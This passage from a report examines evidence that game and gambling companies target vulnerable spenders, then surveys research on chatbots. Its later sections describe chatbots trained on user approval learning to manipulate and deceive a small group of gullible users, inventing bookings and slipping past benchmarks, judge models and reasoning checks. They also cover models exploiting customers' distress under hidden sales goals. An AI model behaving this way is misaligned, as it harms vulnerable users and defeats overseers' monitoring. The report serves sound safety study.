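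The Austrian survey gives better support to the view that many heavy spenders are fine, since 73 of the 85 fell below the cut-off for gaming disorder. Meschik, who also counsels families affected by problem gaming, told Dolan (2026) in an interview for *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority* that most players seem to use in-game purchases without trouble. But a teenager who fell below the cut-off may still have been unhappy about spending €1,000.

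### Reaching vulnerable players without looking for them

The correlation between spending and vulnerability doesn't prove that companies target vulnerable people. People with gambling problems could buy more loot boxes than others even if every player saw identical offers. The surveys compare symptoms with spending and don't record which offers each person received. To show targeting, researchers would need to find that a company treated vulnerable players differently from other players with similar spending, or obtain documents showing how the company chose which players to target.

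However, a company can disproportionately reach vulnerable people without trying to. Suppose it knows only how much each of the 818 paying pupils in Austria has spent, and it sends a special offer to the 85 who have spent the most.

| | Probable gaming disorder | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the offer | 12 | 73 |
| Doesn't get the offer | 31 | 702 |

If the company had picked 85 of the pupils at random, it would have reached four or five with probable gaming disorder. By picking them based on spending, it reaches 12, or 2.7 times as many. Deleting all health and gambling data from its database would not change this result, because the company never used any.

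Spending is still a poor way to find vulnerable people, since this list of the highest spenders misses 31 of the 43 pupils with probable gaming disorder. A company that set limits only for the highest spenders would therefore not protect most of these pupils.

The harm depends on how people respond to a special offer, which none of these surveys measured. Pupils who struggle to control their gaming might find the offer harder to resist. A system that ranked people by persuadability would then select even more of these pupils than one that ranked people by spending. But they might instead be almost as likely to buy without the offer, like Player A in the first section, and then ranking by persuadability would tend to leave them out.

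The process could also reinforce itself if offers lead heavy spenders to spend more, which keeps them on the list for the next offer. Someone who starts buying heavily during a bad month might keep getting offers long after it has passed, and would look like a loyal customer in the company's records. To detect this, the company would have to measure vulnerability, which its system does not track. It could, for example, give the same questionnaire to random samples of players who do and don't get the offers.

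## Documented targeting of susceptible spenders

Lawsuits, leaked documents and former employees have partly revealed how companies choose which customers to pursue. The evidence could support three accusations, each more serious than the last. The first is that a company targets people because they spend a lot, as airlines and hotels do with loyalty schemes. The second is that it keeps targeting them despite signs that the spending is harming them. The third is that it seeks out people because they are vulnerable, for instance because they find it hard to stop spending.

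Marketing records are enough to prove that a company targets spending. Proving that it ignored harm requires evidence of what it knew about the customer at the time, and proving that it sought out vulnerable people requires evidence of how it picked its targets.

### VIP programmes in social casinos

Social casinos, such as Slotomania and DoubleDown Casino, are apps that offer slot machines and other casino games. Players can buy virtual chips with real money but can't cash out what they win. DoubleDown Casino sells packages of chips for up to $499.99, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2021) that the law firm Edelson PC filed against Facebook on behalf of players.

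*How social casinos use Facebook to target the vulnerable* (Halverson, 2019) is an investigation for PBS NewsHour and Reveal, an outlet run by the Center for Investigative Reporting. The journalists obtained leaked documents from a social casino. According to their account, which Edelson PC quotes with the casino's name removed, a VIP system tracked players by their Facebook IDs, closely monitored their play and prodded them to keep spending.

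The broadcast also reported that social casinos used software to spot "proto-whales", players who seemed likely to become heavy spenders, based on signs such as raising their bets and playing often. The companies then marketed heavily to these players.

Needing to bet more and more is also a symptom doctors use to diagnose gambling disorder. A list of proto-whales would therefore probably include a disproportionate number of people with gambling problems. The broadcast described some of the targets as people whose online behaviour "might be a sign of addiction", but this is the journalists' interpretation of the signals. The passage Edelson PC quotes doesn't show a casino or Facebook trying to measure addiction.

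It also doesn't show how persuadable the proto-whales were, since the software predicted only who would spend.

Facebook has continued to help social casinos find customers. In February 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* described the tools Facebook offers them. It named DoubleU Games, DoubleDown's parent company, as a user of "lookalike" advertising, which finds people who resemble a company's existing customers. If a casino supplies a list of its heaviest spenders, and some of them have gambling problems, the tool may well find more people with the same problems.

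Some VIP programmes employ hosts who stay in touch with individual players. According to Top Class Actions, plaintiffs in two class actions said that hosts at Big Fish Casino phoned and emailed players and gave them free chips and access to new games. They also said that these hosts, unlike those at traditional casinos, did not have to cut off players who showed symptoms of addiction.

Hosts can hear things that telemetry doesn't record, such as that a player has borrowed money or wants to stop, so a company that employs them will find it harder to argue that it didn't know about the harm. Losses can also be very large. A woman in Dallas told PBS that she had lost $400,000 gambling online, according to *Social Casinos*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

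The Big Fish litigation ended without a trial of these allegations. In 2018, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed, ruling that the game was illegal gambling under Washington State law. The Washington State Gambling Commission explains that the court considered the chips a "thing of value" because they let people keep playing. Since the ruling was about what counts as gambling, the court didn't need to decide how hosts had treated anyone.

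The defendants then settled for $155 million. According to GeekWire, Churchill Downs, which owned Big Fish from 2014 to 2018, paid $124 million, and the new owner, Aristocrat, paid the rest. *Kater v. Churchill Downs Incorporated* (2021), a U.S. District Court order on the settlement, shows that the defendants also agreed to provide addiction-related resources and a self-exclusion policy, which lets players ask the company to block them. Such a request is a clear sign of harm, but the policy does little for players who can't bring themselves to ask.

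In a similar case that did reach trial, players won damages from High 5 Games, whose social casino games a court had already found to be illegal gambling. Edelson PC, which represented the players, announced the award in *Nearly $25 Million Verdict Follows Landmark Court Ruling*. The firm says trial evidence showed that High 5's employees deliberately targeted users they called "whales", whom the firm describes as people addicted to gambling away large sums in the games.

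If the employees knew that these people were addicted, this would be some of the most serious evidence against any social casino. But the employees called them "whales", and the word "addicted" may have come from the lawyers. The size of the verdict doesn't show whether the employees knew, because a gambling business can be illegal regardless of how it chooses its customers.

Edelson PC's complaint against Facebook also includes sworn statements from players. One woman estimated that she had spent over $40,000 in DoubleDown Casino, including money she needed for bills and food. Another had spent at least $30,000 in Jackpot Party Casino. She said that its owner, Scientific Games, rewarded top spenders to keep them spending, and that the company had twice sent her Christmas gifts, including a robe and a phone charger.

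The gifts suggest that Scientific Games knew she spent a lot. The quoted part of her statement doesn't show whether the company also knew she was getting divorced, partly because of that spending. Two other players had hidden their purchases from their husbands. The casinos could see all of those purchases, but not what the money had been meant for.

The complaint also alleges that social casinos adjust wins and losses to maximise addiction. It quotes DoubleDown's chief executive, who said the company could do things that would send a Las Vegas operator to jail, "because we change the odds just for fun". This is an admission that DoubleDown changed the odds, but it doesn't show that the company gave different players different odds or changed them in response to signs of addiction.

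### Heavy spenders and insiders

For other free-to-play games, much of the evidence is personal testimony. For *Chasing the Whale*, Rose (2013) asked people on game forums and social media how much they had spent on free-to-play games and why.

A man in his mid-20s described spending all his savings on Team Fortress 2 over about six months. His friends had moved away and his wife was working nights, and he was buying keys to open crates that might contain a rare hat. When he had health problems, he couldn't pay the medical bills.

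Steam, the online store that sells the keys, once blocked his credit card because it suspected fraud. He says he had to write to its support staff to explain that he really was spending his savings on the game. So Steam had a way to detect unusual spending, but used it to catch stolen cards. If he remembers his message correctly, he also told the company about the harm. The developer, Valve, did not respond to Rose's requests for comment.

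This man's story is evidence of harm but not of targeting, because he doesn't describe Valve treating him differently from anyone else. A former player of the online war game eRepublik does describe being singled out. He quit after spending more than $30,000. Weeks later, he says, the game's creator tracked him down on Skype, asked why he had left and tried to win him back. Nothing in his account suggests that the creator knew of any harm.

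Rose found these people by asking for volunteers, so the stories can't show how common such experiences are. Many respondents had spent thousands of dollars and felt they had got their money's worth. One had spent over $5,000 on the game Mabinogi, sometimes leaving the rent unpaid to do so, and said it felt like an addiction but didn't regret it.

Ben Cousins, a former senior producer of the free-to-play shooter Battlefield Heroes, told Rose that people could find a few very negative stories about spending on almost any product. He also said that nobody had proved a link between heavy spending and addiction, and called for independent studies. Later surveys, including the one in Austria, did find a link between heavy spending and symptoms of gaming disorder.

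Rose also heard from a former employee of a free-to-play company, and confirmed that the person had worked there. The employee said that the company used metrics to choose features that maximised the time and money players spent, and that its games "find and exploit the right people". The employee didn't explain what the company recorded about individuals or how it identified "the right people". The phrase suggests vulnerable players, but it may simply mean those who paid.

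An anonymous producer gave a more specific account in 2015, which King and colleagues summarise. The producer's company searched its data for highly active players and then designed items for them to buy. It looked at their social-media pages to find out what they liked, and might offer an item in the colours of a player's favourite sports team.

The account is hard to check because neither the producer nor the company is named. It also describes the company looking for people's tastes, not their weaknesses, and someone who loves a football team may be delighted to find a sword in its colours. It is more troubling that the company used information people had shared with friends, and that players probably didn't realise it had made the item with them in mind. The producer described this as one of several tactics for getting certain players to spend more, but King and colleagues don't report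 whether the company knew of any harm.

### Evidence from gambling companies

Online gambling companies also track their customers and run VIP programmes, and journalists and courts have seen more of their records than of game companies' records. But gamblers can win real money, and in many countries gambling companies have legal duties that game companies don't, so their conduct isn't direct evidence of what game companies do.

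At the betting company PointsBet, VIP customers made up 0.5% of sports bettors but generated more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to internal documents seen by The Wall Street Journal (*A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked*, 2025). Companies assign hosts to customers based on how much they bet. The newspaper describes a host at another company, DraftKings, who added a bonus after a customer wrote about quitting.

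In that case, the customer had written about wanting to quit. The host may have treated this as an ordinary threat to take business elsewhere, which companies often answer with a better offer. But a bonus is about the worst possible reply to a customer who is trying to stop gambling, and that customer may write much the same thing as one who is bargaining.

The British company Sky Betting and Gaming has faced the closest legal scrutiny. In 2021, The New York Times reported on data that a former customer had obtained about himself. After he stopped gambling, the company's profiling software labelled him a customer to "win back", and a model estimated how much he would be worth if he started again. A company that uses this label treats everyone who stops gambling as lost revenue, whether they were bored, had run out of money or were recovering from an addiction.

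The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, investigated whether the company had deliberately misused personal data to target vulnerable gamblers. In September 2024, it said it had found no evidence of this, but it did find that the company had shared visitors' data with advertising firms before those visitors could accept or refuse cookies, the small files that websites use to track people. Geldards' *Unlawful data processing* notes that the ICO issued a reprimand, a formal criticism without a fine, for unlawfully processing and sharing data.

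A problem gambler, anonymized in court as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming. He alleged that between 2017 and 2019 it had profiled him and sent him targeted marketing, which made him gamble and lose more. In January 2025, the High Court ruled that the marketing and the profiling behind it were unlawful because his gambling problem had left him unable to consent freely enough.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. According to the judgment, RTM opened his account in April 2017 and received no direct marketing at first. The company's records show that his marketing preferences changed on 26 July, and the messages started two days later. The records also show that in April 2018 he ticked boxes to accept new terms and chose to keep his existing preferences. He couldn't remember doing so, and said he would have ticked the boxes just to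 make the text go away.

The Court of Appeal held that consent depends on what a customer does, such as ticking a box, and on whether the agreement meets certain conditions, such as the company giving people enough information and a free choice. A particular customer's state of mind is irrelevant. The company and the ICO had both suggested that a gambling problem should count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The court rejected this too, because a company would then have to prove that a customer's judgment was sound or that it could not have known about the problem.

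The High Court had accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even "craved" it. Someone can crave an offer and still wish, on reflection, that they had never received it, but such a wish is not part of the Court of Appeal's test for consent.

The Court of Appeal said the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. It found no evidence that the company had used cookies to personalise the emails, calls and special offers that RTM complained about. It also noted that the High Court had not found that the company had grounds to know he was a problem gambler. The company's lawyer had conceded that a gambling company with such grounds couldn't rely on its own "legitimate interests", another legal basis for using personal data, to justify marketing to the customer.

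The UK Supreme Court granted RTM permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, according to its *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). RTM had asked it to decide whether consent has a subjective element, among other issues. He also claims that the company used his data unfairly, and the Court of Appeal suggested that what a company knows about a customer's condition might be relevant to such a claim. The High Court left compensation for a later stage, so it had not worked out how much money, if any, RTM lost because of the marketing.

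### Enforcement against game makers

Regulators have taken several large game companies to task over spending, but mostly for practices that affect all players in the same way.

In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Of this, $275 million was a penalty for alleged violations of children's privacy, and $245 million was for refunds. The FTC alleged that Fortnite's confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and that children could run up charges without a parent's consent. It did not accuse Epic of working out which players were easiest to exploit.

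In a similar case, Cognosphere, the US distributor of the role-playing game Genshin Impact, agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million. The FTC alleged that it had collected children's data unlawfully and misled players about the odds of winning rare prizes from the game's loot boxes. Players also had to convert real money through several virtual currencies, which made it hard to work out what a prize would cost. Cognosphere said many of the allegations were inaccurate, but agreed not to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

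Wagner (2026) reports in *European Consumer Protection Agencies Take Action Game Companies With Ingame Purchases* that European consumer authorities are pursuing nine companies over their use of in-game currencies, to bring their practices into line with EU rules. The companies are Activision Blizzard King, Crytek, InnoGames, Mojang, Plarium, PLR, Riot, Supercell and Ubisoft.

In-game currencies can hide prices. If an item costs 600 gems and gems come only in packs of 500, a player must buy two packs and has 400 gems left, which may encourage another purchase. This can mislead careful adults as well as children, even if the company knows nothing about the player.

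Washington State has also sued Playtika and Aristocrat. The state attorney general's office alleges that people in Washington have lost more than $225 million to the companies' unlicensed casino apps since September 2020. It says the apps don't ask for players' ages and that Playtika's Bingo Blitz appeals to children with a cartoon cat. If so, Playtika is trying to attract a vulnerable group, but with the same cartoon for everyone rather than by profiling individuals.

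None of these cases shows whether game companies profile vulnerable players. Regulators can document a confusing button with a screenshot, but they would need a company's internal data to prove that it sends different offers to people who struggle to stop. Regulators have less reason to demand that data when they can win a case about the button.

### How serious the evidence is

| Evidence | What it would show | How well established |
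|---|---|---|
| Leaked social-casino documents | Targeting spending | Journalists saw the documents |
| Anonymous producer | Targeting highly active players, using their tastes | Anonymous and second-hand |
| Sky Betting and Gaming's profiles | Targeting based mainly on transactions | The company accepts that it profiled customers |
| Big Fish hosts | Targeting despite signs of harm | Alleged, then settled without a trial |
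| DraftKings host | Targeting despite signs of harm | Reported by journalists |
| High 5 employees | Targeting vulnerability, if they knew the "whales" were addicted | The winning lawyers' account of trial evidence |
| Former free-to-play employee | Possibly targeting vulnerability | Anonymous, but Rose confirmed the employment |
| FTC and European cases | Confusing design and currencies, or misuse of children's data | FTC cases settled; European action under way |

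Companies almost certainly target spending. Internal documents and a company's own position in court both support this, and many companies would see nothing wrong with it.

There is less evidence that some companies keep targeting customers who show signs of harm, but it is credible, especially for gambling companies. It comes mainly from VIP programmes, where an employee called a host talks to the customer. This may be because hosts behave worse than software, but also because their messages leave a readable record. When an algorithm sends a bonus to someone who has just tried to delete the app, nobody writes anything a journalist could quote.

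The evidence that companies look for vulnerability itself is weak. It consists of a law firm's description of its opponent and a former employee's general accusation. No document in these cases shows a company scoring people for addiction or loneliness and sending more offers to those with high scores. The ICO looked for deliberate targeting of vulnerable gamblers at Sky Betting and Gaming and didn't find it.

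British gambling companies must monitor customers for signs of harm, so their databases may contain something close to a vulnerability score. An investigator could check whether the marketing software had access to that score, and whether customers got more or fewer offers when their scores rose. Most game companies have no such duty, so they may not keep such scores.

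## Training simulations in which a chatbot learns whom to manipulate

Software can learn to single out vulnerable people without a vulnerability score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation described in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). A chatbot they trained to win its users' approval learned to give harmful advice to the few users who rewarded such advice, while treating everyone else properly.

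Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Ratings from users, such as a thumbs up, cost nothing to collect, and optimising for them can make a product more popular. But a chatbot trained on users' ratings could learn whom to manipulate, because users tell it about themselves and some chatbots keep notes on them between conversations. Annotators' ratings mostly don't carry this risk, since a chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply.

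### Training on approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The software picked situations from a stock of about 128,000, which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. Each included a message from a user.
2. The chatbot replied. In some settings the conversation then continued for another exchange.
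3. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
4. The software labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down".
5. A training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.

The updated chatbot then repeated the same steps until its ratings stopped rising. It could find new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and training reinforced the replies that users liked.

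The researchers tried four settings. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that harmful replies could win.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Gave appropriate advice | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the reservation tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Mentioned the problem | Claimed success, ignored the error or talked the user out of booking |
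| Risky choices: the user is unsure about trying something, such as smoking | Mostly gave safe advice | Left out the risks, and many more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question hints at their views | Already tended to agree | Agreed even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The chatbot told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication wouldn't make much difference. In the booking setting, it invented reservations even though the error messages included an instruction not to give false information. The team trained Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, as well as Llama.

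The setting with risky choices comes closest to persuadability as this report defines it. After each reply, a model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the risky choice, and the software used that estimate to decide whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happier with their chatbot.

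### Learning to recognise 2% of users

Many people who ask a therapist about an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse to relapse, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users approved when the chatbot validated harmful wishes, and the others approved when it gave appropriate advice.

The chatbot could see notes on each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. For gameable users, the researchers had Claude write character traits implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' traits implied that they could make their own decisions.

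Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving normally with the other 98%. It was almost as harmful to gameable users when they were rare as when they were common.

In one pair of test cases, a small difference in the notes about a user changed the chatbot's response. Both cases describe Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and wants to control his anger. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the chatbot praised his courage and suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

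Nobody programmed the chatbot to profile anyone. Targeting simply earned the highest ratings, as some invented numbers show:

| | Rating for validation | Rating for honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable users (2%) | 9 | 5 |
| Other users (98%) | 3 | 8 |

Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 7.94 points, validating everyone earns 3.12, and validating only the gameable users earns 8.02. A manager watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the 0.08-point gain over honest advice, but training can still reinforce this behavior because it works on individual conversations.

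*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post about the experiment, argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share of the total. If so, the problem is worse for larger services. A service with 10 million users could get 10,000 examples from a group that makes up only 0.1% of them.

The chatbot in the therapy setting learned how a user's approval would change with its reply, which is a kind of uplift. But the runs did not measure whether validation changed users' behaviour by making them more likely to take a drug or lose their temper.

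### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose a reviewer reads $n$ randomly chosen conversations with different users, and harm appears only with 2% of users. The chance that the sample includes none of them is

$$(1-0.02)^n$$

A reviewer who reads 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none of these users, and one who reads 50 has about a 36% chance. The reviewer would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the chatbot misbehaved in only a tenth of its conversations with these users, a reviewer reading 100 would miss the problem 82% of the time. A reviewer who found one bad reply among 100 might take it for a random mistake.

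Standard benchmarks can be even less informative, because their questions don't include notes describing the user as gullible. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language, all scored so that lower is better.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
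| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three benchmarks. A larger benchmark wouldn't detect the harmful behaviour either if none of its questions contained the cues that trigger it.

A reader of the blog post suggested running the tests with each user's stored notes included. The team replied that this would be feasible and would probably catch some but not all of the harm. Developers could also ask the chatbot the same question with different notes, as in the two versions of Mateo, and look for replies that change more than they should.

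### Planted cues and simulated users

One objection is that the researchers planted the pattern that the chatbot found. They decided which users would reward harmful advice and then had Claude describe those users as gullible. Carroll said in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that the team had set the users' traits itself.

The team's reply was to run four more versions of the therapy experiment with different cues:

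| Difference between gameable and other users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in the opening message, with no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than in the original version |
| Subtle differences in the opening message, with no notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
| No difference at the start | It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
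| Notes suggesting a liking for red or for blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than in the original version |

The results with colours show that the cue doesn't have to mention weakness. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the original model more careful. An auditor who checked only how a chatbot treated people described as vulnerable would miss targeting based on colour.

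However, half the users were gameable in all four versions, so none of them shows that a chatbot can find a rare group from subtle cues, as it would probably have to in real life. With the invented ratings above, validating someone gets a higher expected rating only if there is at least a 56% chance that they are gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue would have to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. Planted notes can easily be that informative. The correlations between personality and play in video games are far less informative, though a long conversation may supply many cues that add up.

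The feedback is also artificial. Real users who like being flattered might rate honest advice highly on another day, or never press the button. Williams and colleagues respond that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not measure how often it does. Their argument needs only a small group of real users whose feedback rewards harm. They give good reasons to expect one, including that people like being agreed with and often rate advice before its consequences appear. Some people might also reward harmful replies deliberately. It is less clear that this group would be recognisable enough, and its feedback consistent enough, for a chatbot to learn to target it.

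The model was small even for 2024. The team expects better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the incentive comes from the feedback and not from KTO. But a newer model might also start with stronger safeguards, so we can't tell from size alone whether it would manipulate users more or less.

### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data, which consists of examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. With one of the safety datasets, the therapy chatbot's scores fell to 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxic language, all better than before training. A company relying on those tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

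They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The team thinks it learned from the mild cases that remained. If slightly more indulgent replies always get better ratings, training pushes the chatbot further in that direction, beyond anything in the approved examples. The judge eventually rejected almost 100% of the therapy conversations, so it might have protected users better by blocking replies before they were sent.

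In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false bookings but missed a subtler tactic. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about subtitles. When the tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention the error, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This may be worse for the user than a lie about a booking, which they would eventually discover. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each tactic is removed.

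Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weakness, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but the model concluded that they were wrong.

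### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot has little information about which users want validation. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Other forum members had judged half the posters to be in the wrong.

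This chatbot became more willing to side with everyone, rather than targeting particular users. The original model told about 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure stayed the same when training included no validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in their share.

Asking for honesty barely helped. Among posters at fault, the rise was 11 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't. The chatbot could still distinguish people at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but it took people's side more readily.

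When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it did learn to target those seeking validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of people with other goals. The two experiments are compatible, because a chatbot that can identify the users who reward validation learns to target them, while one that can't may flatter everyone. Keeping users' histories from a chatbot could therefore prevent targeting without preventing the harm.

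When Zhang and colleagues labelled users with a meaningless tag, the chatbot did not learn to target users by it, although Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned to use favourite colours. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only once, and training went differently in that run, so it doesn't settle whether arbitrary cues are enough for a chatbot to learn whom to target.

Standard benchmarks did not detect this change either. Zhang and colleagues also tested six chatbots that others had trained for empathy and released. When posters who were at fault had asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than their original models did. Those chatbots differed from the originals in several ways, so the mixture of users may not be the cause.

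### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would exploit a customer's weakness without further training. They gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant and a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards an option the model would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the assistant used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

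To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a problem with customers who said the opposite (for example, that money was not an issue). Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's choice, and 12 exploited distress or money worries to do it. In the newest Gemini model they tested, the instruction raised exploitation 19 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and 22 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't.

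Two OpenAI models behaved much better. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's choice in no more than 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit a customer's finances when money was tight. So safeguards against this are possible, though the study doesn't show whether they would still work after repeated training on users' approval.

The study shows that many models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, a behaviour that training on approval or sales could reinforce. The models received their goal in an instruction, so the study doesn't show them discovering manipulation for themselves. The customers were invented, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether real people would follow the advice.

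They also trained software to judge, from the customer's message and a reply that pushed an option, whether the reply exploited what the customer had disclosed. It was correct 83% of the time. Such software could screen every conversation, which would avoid the problem of small samples, but theirs made more mistakes on replies to vulnerable customers than to others.

### Feedback from real people

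There is some evidence that training on real people's feedback can also produce deception. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which such training led models to mislead human annotators about answers to factual and coding questions. Those models misled annotators in general and did not target the gullible ones.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers to everybody else. Although this was deliberate sabotage, it supports the idea that a small group's ratings can change a model's behaviour.

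*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured how models affected real people's beliefs and decisions in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. This matters for the simulations because they mostly judged harm by reading the chatbot's replies, and even an appalling reply may not persuade anyone.

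### Compared with a game that learns to keep players

A game system that optimises retention and a chatbot trained on approval both learn from people's responses. The chatbot's replies vary by chance during training, so similar users get different ones, which is a form of random assignment.

Simulated users also let a chatbot try different treatments on the same user from the same starting point, which no game company can do with real players. Zhang and colleagues had their chatbot hold four separate conversations with the same simulated user at each step of training, so it could learn from how the user's responses differed.

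The main difference is that the chatbot writes its own interventions, whereas EOMM can only choose opponents and Tencent's system hands out bonuses that employees have designed. The booking chatbot distracted one user from a failed reservation by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, a question no employee had to think of.

This also makes the chatbot harder to inspect. An auditor of Tencent's system could check which players had a high estimated response and which bonus they received. Williams and colleagues' chatbot produced no such estimate and had no list of tactics, so an auditor would have to work out whom it targeted and how by comparing the messages it sent different people.

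## Experiments on trait inference and personalised persuasion by chatbots

Williams and colleagues' chatbot could target gullible users because it had notes describing them. Without such notes, a chatbot would have to infer a user's traits from the conversation and then use them to be more persuasive. Researchers have tested both steps on real people, usually in separate experiments.

### Guessing traits from what people write

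By 2023, language models could guess facts about people from their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested models on real Reddit profiles, and the models' first guesses at attributes such as location, income and sex were right up to 85% of the time.

Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated 0.29 on average with people's own questionnaire scores. That accounts for only about 8% of the variation, but no single measure of play correlated as strongly with personality among the thousands of Battlefield players.

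How well a chatbot can infer personality from conversation depends heavily on what it talks about. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) found that a GPT-4 chatbot could estimate personality moderately well if it steered the conversation towards the subject. When it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, the average correlation was only 0.117, which explains about 1% of the variation. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for a chatbot that interviewed people to assess their personality.

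An interview like that is close to a spoken questionnaire, and someone asking for help with a spreadsheet reveals much less. But an assistant could easily slip in a few personal questions. Peters and colleagues' participants didn't seem to mind such questions, since they rated the ordinary assistant lower than the chatbots that asked more about them.

Months of ordinary use might also reveal more about a person than a single conversation does. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a classifier on them. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that it predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy. That would be a modest improvement over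 chance if the classifier chose between two equally common categories, but a large one if it chose among three.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked the model Llama-3.3-70B to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the guesses with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both failing to identify members of a group and wrongly including others.

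The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age group. Always guessing India, where 43% of the participants lived, would score 0.26 on country. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the evidence for country and gender. The country score may be inflated because the model may have seen questions that mentioned a local city. The paper's introduction says the researchers removed place names, but its methods section describes detecting them only for a separate audit.

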